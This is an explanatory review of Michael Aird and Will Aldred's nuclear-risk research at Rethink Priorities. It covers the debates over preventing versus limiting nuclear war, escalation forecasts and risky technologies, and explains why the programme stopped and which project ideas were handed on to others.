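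Limiting the growth of arsenals looks like one of the better options. Aird and Aldred thought it more neglected than disarmament or non-proliferation, so some of the easier work might remain undone. The rating for hotlines fits reasonably well with the 2024 expert survey, in which a communications network between leaders was the favourite policy. The ratings for accidents are harder to accept, because an accidental explosion would threaten the long-term future mainly by leading to a nuclear attack. It is odd to expect a major benefit from preventing accidents and only a small one from stopping states from responding to them with nuclear weapons. The last four rows in the table mostly give Aldred's own views, which are especially tentative, because the two did less research on the later goals.

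They thought the scarcest resources for many goals were advocacy by people with strong political connections and work by people suited to diplomacy. A small team of generalist researchers could supply little of either.

Aird and Aldred wrote up only the first of the four categories, prevention. They thought it the least promising for additional effort, partly because the mainstream nuclear security community already worked on some of its goals. They ran out of time to write up the other three categories, left very rough notes on them, and suggested that junior researchers take up the missing parts.

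They also warned that well-meant goals backfire more easily in this field than in many others, largely because of deterrence. A government may hold back from nuclear war because it expects the war to be ruinous. If treaties, defences or food reserves reduce the expected damage, it may become more willing to take the risk. A measure that cut the damage from a war by 20% would do more harm than good if it made war more than 25% more likely. Complete disarmament could also backfire, because states no longer deterred by nuclear weapons might fight more conventional wars or develop other dangerous technologies. The first problem applies most directly to limiting the damage from a war, which Aird and Aldred thought more promising than preventing one. The review therefore most needed to answer this objection in the parts that were missing.

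### Preventing any nuclear war or limiting the worst ones

Sarah Weiler, a 2022 CERI fellow, disagreed with putting prevention last. During the fellowship, she heard someone say that small nuclear conflicts essentially didn't matter to longtermists. In *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022), she argued that preventing any use of nuclear weapons in war should be a core priority. Aird's view was less extreme than the one she had heard, since he gave some weight to the political effects of small wars.

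She argued that a single use of a nuclear weapon could lead to catastrophe in several ways. The war might escalate, or the precedent might make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons in later conflicts. Even without further nuclear attacks, countries might become too distrustful to cooperate on other dangers, including advanced AI. She also thought it virtually impossible to estimate how likely these consequences were, or whether preparing for them now would work. She feared that describing some nuclear wars as small or unimportant would weaken the taboo against using the weapons, and that money spent on the worst cases would leave less for prevention.

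Her first two points are in tension. If nobody can estimate how likely the consequences are, it is hard to argue that they are large enough in expectation to deserve priority. Uncertainty also affects efforts to prevent war. Weiler answered that prevention at least starts from the present world, which people know something about, whereas preparation has to start from a world after nuclear use, which might be very different. This is a reasonable argument against elaborate plans for the aftermath, but a weaker one against simple measures such as finding ways to produce food without much sunlight.

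A commenter who had worked for ALLFED objected that the goals overlap. He argued that understanding how wars escalate helps whether the next step is from no weapons to ten or from ten to a hundred, and that food preparations would also help after a huge volcanic eruption. He guessed that at least 100 times as many people worked on preventing nuclear war and warning policymakers about it as on the worst cases and how to respond to them. Weiler conceded that if most of this work served both purposes, her argument about diverted resources was "largely moot". But she still worried about the moral hazard that preparations might make nuclear war seem less unthinkable and preventing it less urgent.

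Another ALLFED researcher tried to measure this effect. Research on nuclear winter had raised the expected death toll of a nuclear war from hundreds of millions to billions, an increase of roughly 1,000%. Before the Cold War ended, arsenals shrank by about 20%, which might have reduced the potential damage by 10%. If so large an increase in expected harm reduced the potential damage by only 10%, fear has a weak effect on arsenals, and moral hazard would cancel only about 1% of the benefit of preparing.

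Weiler replied that there was no good reason to attribute the 20% cut to fear of nuclear winter, or to assume that such fear has no influence on leaders in a crisis. She was right about both. The calculation is about how many weapons states keep, but the more serious worry is how willing they are to fight. But she said she couldn't really imagine evidence that would substantially dissolve her concern. She accepted that food preparations looked tractable but objected that they would address only one of the many consequences of a nuclear war.

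Christian Ruhl came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023 in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for philanthropists. He argued that the harm from a nuclear war grows faster than the war's size, so funders should try to minimise the total expected damage, even where that goal diverges from disarmament or non-use. He favoured "right of boom" work, which deals with problems that arise after the first nuclear weapon goes off, such as keeping a war limited and ending it. He thought philanthropists had severely neglected this work, possibly for ideological reasons. They had little money to spend, because the MacArthur Foundation was leaving the field and total philanthropic spending on nuclear security was falling to about $30 million a year.

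Larger wars are also rarer, so the case for focusing on them depends on whether the harm rises faster than the probability falls. Among past conventional wars, those at least ten times as deadly have been about 40 times as rare. If nuclear wars followed this pattern, a war ten times as large would deserve more attention only if it were more than 40 times as bad. But the Metaculus forecasts that Grilo used imply that a war of more than 1,000 detonations is only about 3.5 times less likely than one of more than 100. On those figures, Ruhl's emphasis on large wars would be justified even if harm rose only in proportion to the number of detonations.

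It is less clear that anyone knows how to stop a nuclear war from escalating. The Carnegie paper *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* uses its participants' estimates to calculate how much a 1% cut in the chance of each step of escalation would reduce the chance of nuclear strikes on a US state. The largest reductions generally came from cuts to late steps, such as the step from US nuclear use to a strike on a US state. This is partly a result of the method, since a conflict can skip some early steps and still reach the late ones. The calculation also ignores how hard each 1% cut would be to achieve. When asked for one practical way to make the step with the largest effect less likely, participants often struggled to think of any, especially for late steps.

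The participants were fairly hopeful that a nuclear war could stay limited. About two thirds of their forecasts implied that if an adversary used a nuclear weapon in its region, the conflict was more likely to end at that level than at either of the higher ones. The researchers also suggested discouraging states from putting their nuclear forces on alert early in a crisis, a more tractable target that comes before first use. The estimates implied that any alert had a 40–45% chance of coming before 100 more people had died. States have alerted their forces several times, so analysts understand this step better than the later ones.

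Ruhl makes a good case that money is scarce for work on what happens after nuclear weapons are first used, but the Carnegie workshops suggest that practical ideas may also be scarce. If so, a funder might do best to fund research on possible measures before trying to carry them out. Ruhl's agreement with Aird and Aldred should also count for less than agreement between independent assessments, because Aird and Aldred referred readers to an earlier report of his on the same theme.

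### New technologies

Both prevention and damage limitation could become harder as technology changes. In their review of technological developments, Aird and Aldred rated each development on three criteria. Importance meant how much it would affect the odds and consequences of nuclear conflict if it happened. "Likelihood/closeness" meant how likely it was in the coming decade or decades. Steerability meant how far thoughtful altruists, especially those connected with effective altruism, could influence whether and how people developed and used it. Aird and Aldred expected this influence to come mainly through the US government and, to a much lesser extent, the British government.

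One of their examples was the radiological or "salted" bomb, which would spread extra radioactive fallout to make a large area uninhabitable. A layer of ordinary cobalt around a thermonuclear bomb would do this, because neutrons from the explosion would turn the cobalt into radioactive cobalt-60. As far as the public knows, nobody has built such a weapon. But Russia was developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that a Russian government document described as a way to contaminate wide areas. Estimates of its yield ranged from 2 to 100 megatons. Aird and Aldred rated radiological weapons medium for importance, medium to high for likelihood and medium to low for steerability. The last rating makes sense if the main developer is Russia, whose government they thought far harder to influence.

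Atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom, was the only development Aird and Aldred rated high for importance, but they rated it low for likelihood. They rated advances in AI capabilities medium to high on both, and medium for steerability. Only cyberattack and defence capabilities received the same three ratings, so these two areas look like the best candidates for attention. However, Aird and Aldred did not combine the ratings into a ranking, and their "likelihood/closeness" rating mixes how likely a development is with how soon it might happen. A technology that will almost certainly arrive in 20 years might get the same rating as one that may arrive next year or never.

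A development can also change from dangerous to helpful over time, which a single importance rating cannot show. In a comment on the review, its authors quoted a 2018 report by Geist and Lohn, whose workshop participants thought AI would be riskiest just after it made a new capability possible, such as tracking an enemy's forces. Errors and misunderstandings would be relatively likely then, but might become rarer as the systems improved and people learned their limits.

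Aird and Aldred had hoped to discuss what to do about these technologies, but they ran out of time and offered only preliminary, patchy remarks. They thought this question might be one of the most valuable directions for further research on nuclear risk. When Aird later proposed it as a project for other researchers, he rated its importance medium to high and its tractability medium.

A commenter on Rethink Priorities' post objected that the review focused on what might turn a conventional war into a nuclear one and neglected what might start the conventional war. Drones, for example, create a new kind of incident. Shooting down an uncrewed Chinese balloon over the United States is very different from shooting down a crewed Chinese fighter, even if the two have the same capabilities. If American and Chinese leaders disagree about how serious an incident is, one side may provoke a fight without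 meaning to. Cyberattacks raise a similar problem, since nobody knows how the public would react to one that damaged the power grid. Aird and Aldred had good reason to take this objection seriously, because in their review of intermediate goals they had judged that preventing armed conflict involving nuclear-armed states would greatly reduce nuclear risk.

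## Why the work stopped and what was handed on

Aird gave his reasons for leaving in a footnote to the list of research ideas he and Aldred published in April 2022. His main reason was that a funder had offered Rethink Priorities a large grant to build a large AI governance team, and he and his manager agreed that he should help manage the team. He added that he was only one person and lacked some of the knowledge, skills and connections the nuclear projects required, in fields such as national security, international relations and climate modelling.

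### The grant and the move

Aird did not name the funder or the amount. The funder was probably Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. It recommended $2,728,319 over two years for Rethink Priorities to expand its AI governance research. The recommendation was probably made in March 2022, judging by Longterm Wiki's record of a later grant, *Rethink Priorities — AI Governance Research (2023)*. Open Philanthropy had already agreed to a contract worth $612,185 for research it thought might inform its own grants on AI policy.

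The larger sum fits Aird's description. Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $2.1 million in total in 2021, and a new researcher cost it about $130,000 a year, so the grant could pay for roughly ten researchers for two years. Aird changed jobs some months before March 2022, but by November 2021 Rethink Priorities was already hiring for a team to take on AI governance projects "on behalf of Open Philanthropy".

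Rethink Priorities also needed managers. In a public Q&A that month, its staff said management was probably their biggest people-related limit on growth. Aird had joined partly because he expected to be good at managing research, and after a year he was more confident that he should aim for a career in it. He also wanted to start fewer posts or abandon them sooner, finish more of what he started, and pay more attention to whether an important decision-maker was likely to act on the result.

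The new job suited those aims. Aird planned to concentrate on AI governance partly because he would be doing work that "Luke" thought useful, presumably Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the 2021 contract for Open Philanthropy. Rethink Priorities had to find most users for the nuclear research after publishing it, whereas the AI governance team started with a funder that wanted its results.

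Rethink Priorities said at the time that its other longtermist researchers might continue the nuclear work. In 2022 they turned mainly to very large projects for reducing existential risk, which left no obvious person to take over the nuclear programme.

### What Aird still thought about nuclear risk

In his 2021 draft on common mistakes, Aird called nuclear risk "one of the most important problems in the world today", and his reason for leaving was not that he had found it mattered little. He thought the effective altruism community might need to spend substantially more on it or substantially less, and he was unsure which, even though he reckoned he was among the 5 to 20 members best informed on the question.

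In *Nuclear weapons*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recommends work on nuclear risk but considers it less pressing than its top priorities, such as AI. It puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20–50% and the existential risk from one at around 0.01%.

Aird's ranges of 2 to 1,000 people and $200,000 to $100 million a year are 90% intervals for what his own best guess would be after another year of full-time research, by people well suited to it, on some of the topics in his list. He based them on the movement's size at the time and left out nuclear work done mainly for other purposes, such as training for AI governance. Both ends work out to $100,000 per person, so the two ranges are the same estimate in different units. He spent about 90 minutes on them and called them "fairly made-up and unstable".

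The width of these intervals is a reason to do more research. They would have been narrow if Aird had expected another year of work to teach him little and so barely change his best guess. A commenter who was surprised by his uncertainty asked how much of it another half-year would have resolved. Nobody replied, but from the intervals, Aird evidently thought a full year could change his best guess a lot. That may have been optimistic, since a year of half-time work had left him so unsure.

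Another commenter thought it was "a great decision" for the movement to focus more on AI, because nuclear risk was so hard to reduce. They thought it implausible that the United States, Russia and China would give up their missile silos, that the United States would stop pursuing missile defence, or that any great power would stop developing anti-satellite weapons. They added that even getting the United States to promise not to use nuclear weapons first had proved impossible, and that a huge community of capable people already worked on the problem.

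These are good reasons to doubt that a small movement could change the great powers' main military programmes, but weaker reasons to stop the research, most of which was meant to find out which less ambitious measures were worth trying. The commenter also suggested further research on nuclear winter.

### Eleven projects for other people

Aird wanted other researchers to take up the projects he would have liked to do himself. He rated each project on importance, tractability, neglectedness and outsourceability. He counted a project as more tractable if it already had drafts or notes. His neglectedness ratings accounted for work that others had done or were likely to do anyway. Outsourceability meant how well it would work to fund or persuade people outside effective altruism to do the project.

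| Project | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Outsourceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate goals | High | Medium | Medium/high | Medium |
| Risky technological developments | Medium/high | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Climate, agricultural and famine effects | High | Medium/low | Medium | Medium/high |
| Response to funders leaving the field | Medium | Medium/high | Medium/low | Medium |
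| Impact of nuclear-risk organisations and programmes | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Overview of projects and stakeholders | Medium/low | High | Medium/low | Medium |
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Polling and message testing | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium/high |
| Neartermist cost-effectiveness | Medium/low | Medium/high | Medium/low | Low |
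| Effects of fallout | Medium/low | Medium | Medium/low | Medium |
| Worst plausible conflicts | Medium/low | Medium | Medium/low | Low |

Aird called the ratings rough and had low confidence in them. They do not account for how long a project would take or how well it would suit a particular person. Fit matters for a beginner, who might learn more from the easy overview of projects and stakeholders than from a more important project they could not finish.

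Aird rated the climate and famine project high for importance, but it is the only project he rated below medium for tractability. A successor would have to estimate every step between burning cities and famine. Aird suggested some low-effort methods that would suit many of the projects: summarising existing studies, questioning experts by email, putting reasonable estimates into a simple model, or writing forecasting questions.

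The commenter who favoured AI suggested estimating the probability of each step separately and multiplying the results. For example, smoke from wildfires and from burning oil wells in the Gulf could show how high soot is likely to rise. The commenter guessed the chance of agricultural collapse was about 5%, but David Denkenberger of ALLFED had reported 20% from a simulation.

Modest disagreements about each step can produce a gap that large. If each of four steps had a 67% chance, the chance of all four happening would be 20%. At 47% each, it would be 5%. The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A war that burns many cities would probably also disrupt trade, so treating harvest failure and trade failure as independent would underestimate the chance of a severe famine.

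The researcher would also need to know where the weapons would fall. Aird's notes include an interview in which Luke Oman, a nuclear winter researcher, considered arsenals 100 times as large. Oman expected the damage to grow less than proportionally, because there is a limited number of cities to burn. He thought that beyond a certain number of weapons, the extent of the Southern Hemisphere's involvement would matter more, because a standard scenario puts most of the soot over the northern middle and high latitudes.

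Generalists could gather this evidence but not run new climate models, which is probably why Aird thought outsiders could do much of the project. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, funded such outsiders through ten grants for research on nuclear war. The grants totaled $3.56 million, including $1 million for the work of the climate scientists Alan Robock and Brian Toon.

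### The appendix

Aird put many other ideas into an appendix, *Additional nuclear risk research ideas* (2022). He thought some of them were no less important than the main eleven, but he had run out of time to describe them properly. One was the programme's central question: what share of the movement's resources should go to nuclear risk? He left notes and a skeleton plan for answering it.

The appendix also lists the missing models of wars between particular countries as a project for someone else. Rodriguez, Aldred and Aird had all done some work on these and had notes to share. The commenter on the main list suggested that a country devastated by one rival might attack another to stop it from dominating the world afterwards. China might, for example, fire its remaining weapons at India after a war with the United States. A model of only two countries would miss the deaths from such an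 attack.

Research on treaties, part of the original task, also ended up in the appendix. Rodriguez had studied whether the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons might lead states to disarm through legal channels, and Aird had planned a sequel on informal ones. He guessed that it would take about four weeks, saw that he had earlier estimated twelve, and settled on six. He thought that a funder would not be able to decide whether to support the campaign for the treaty from the finished sequel alone, because that depended on what size and mix of arsenals would be best, another question he had started on and left in the appendix.

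Some of the notes concern wars far larger than would be possible with today's arsenals. Aird quoted Carl Shulman, who pointed out that the United States spent about a tenth of its GDP on its military at the height of the Cold War but more recently only about a thirtieth, or $700 billion a year. Returning to the old share would mean spending about $2.1 trillion a year. Half of that would buy roughly 20,000 intercontinental missiles a year at $50 million each, or 10,000 at the upper end of Shulman's cost range. He thought that, with several warheads on each missile, the United States and China could have millions of warheads within about a decade.

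Aird thought it unlikely that any state would even double its arsenal in the coming decades. This may help explain why *How bad would the worst plausible nuclear conflict scenarios be?* (MichaelA, 2023) rated the study of such extremes medium to low in importance. Still, the calculation shows that the present number of warheads reflects political choices more than economic limits.

Other entries are smaller or riskier. Aird thought that charting how the explosive power of each country's weapons had changed over time would take less than a week, perhaps only a day. He was more hesitant about encouraging effective altruists to seek influential positions in non-Western nuclear states. Those states might see this as foreign interference, and he wondered whether even discussing the idea did harm. On AI and nuclear weapons, he wrote only that the area seemed important and that he had no precise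 research question.

### How the drafts came out

Aldred did much of the editing that made the drafts publishable, work that Aird called "heroic". Rethink Priorities had supported the work, but Aird published the list in a personal capacity because he had no time to bring it to the organisation's usual standard. Aird and Aldred's review of technological developments opens with a similar warning that they wrote it quickly and checked it less carefully than they would a research report.

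At first most of the project descriptions were online documents linked from the list, and Aird asked readers whether each should have its own post. He posted them separately a year later, on 15 April 2023. One reason was to give people on upcoming summer research fellowships ideas to choose from (MichaelA, 2023, *How should EAs react to funders pulling out*).

Aird wrote most of the project ideas in late 2021 and did not revise them after Russia invaded Ukraine. On the page that collects the series, *Nuclear risk research project ideas*, he warned that he had not updated them for changes in his own views either, so the ratings may not reflect what he believed in 2023.

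Funding had also changed. In the appendix, Aird had suggested that the large new FTX Future Fund made it less important to compare the cost-effectiveness of different causes, because the movement could afford to pursue many at once. But the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund went bankrupt in November 2022, so anyone choosing a project the following spring had more reason to care about such comparisons than Aird's notes suggested.

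### What other people took up

The list reached new researchers most directly through the Cambridge fellowship. Aldred (2022), the fellowship's nuclear risk coordinator, told applicants that the list contained some of the highest-impact projects they could choose, though he also welcomed their own proposals. Time permitting, he and Aird offered to share unpublished notes, comment on drafts and introduce researchers to possible mentors or people who might use their work.

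Two of the 2022 fellows worked on subjects close to those in Aird's notes. Peter Rautenbach studied AI in nuclear command systems, and Sarah Weiler examined the case for focusing on the largest wars. Weiler's argument is close to a question Aird had asked in the appendix, whether smaller wars might do lasting damage by making countries less willing to cooperate. The list may have influenced the fellows, or the same questions may only have interested people in the same small community. The two projects at the top of the table also led to long public reviews, but Aird and Aldred wrote these themselves.

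Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, started a nuclear security programme in early 2022. One of the main conclusions of Aird's research, which he reached before he learned of Longview's plans, was that a funder like Longview should hire a grantmaker for nuclear risk. The programme is therefore better evidence that others agreed with him than that his research influenced them. Aird encouraged readers to apply for its jobs and to think of Longview as a possible user of their research. He disclosed that Longview had given Rethink Priorities some funding.

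### Aird and the AI governance team

In his new role, Aird worked on a survey about intermediate goals in AI governance, which the team sent to 229 people. The survey is listed in his Rethink Priorities staff profile, *Michael Aird*. He had also organised the nuclear review around intermediate goals, but this time the team asked a large group for their views at the outset.

The team later outgrew its original department. Rethink Priorities launched the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities' 2023 Summary, 2024 Strategy, and Funding Gaps*. The following year, Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended a combined $2.1 million for the institute and several of Rethink Priorities' own programmes. Rethink Priorities has since said that the former AI governance staff work "under a new banner", and that it supports more than 50 people on AI projects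 outside its own research teams. Aird is no longer at Rethink Priorities, which lists him as a former senior research manager.
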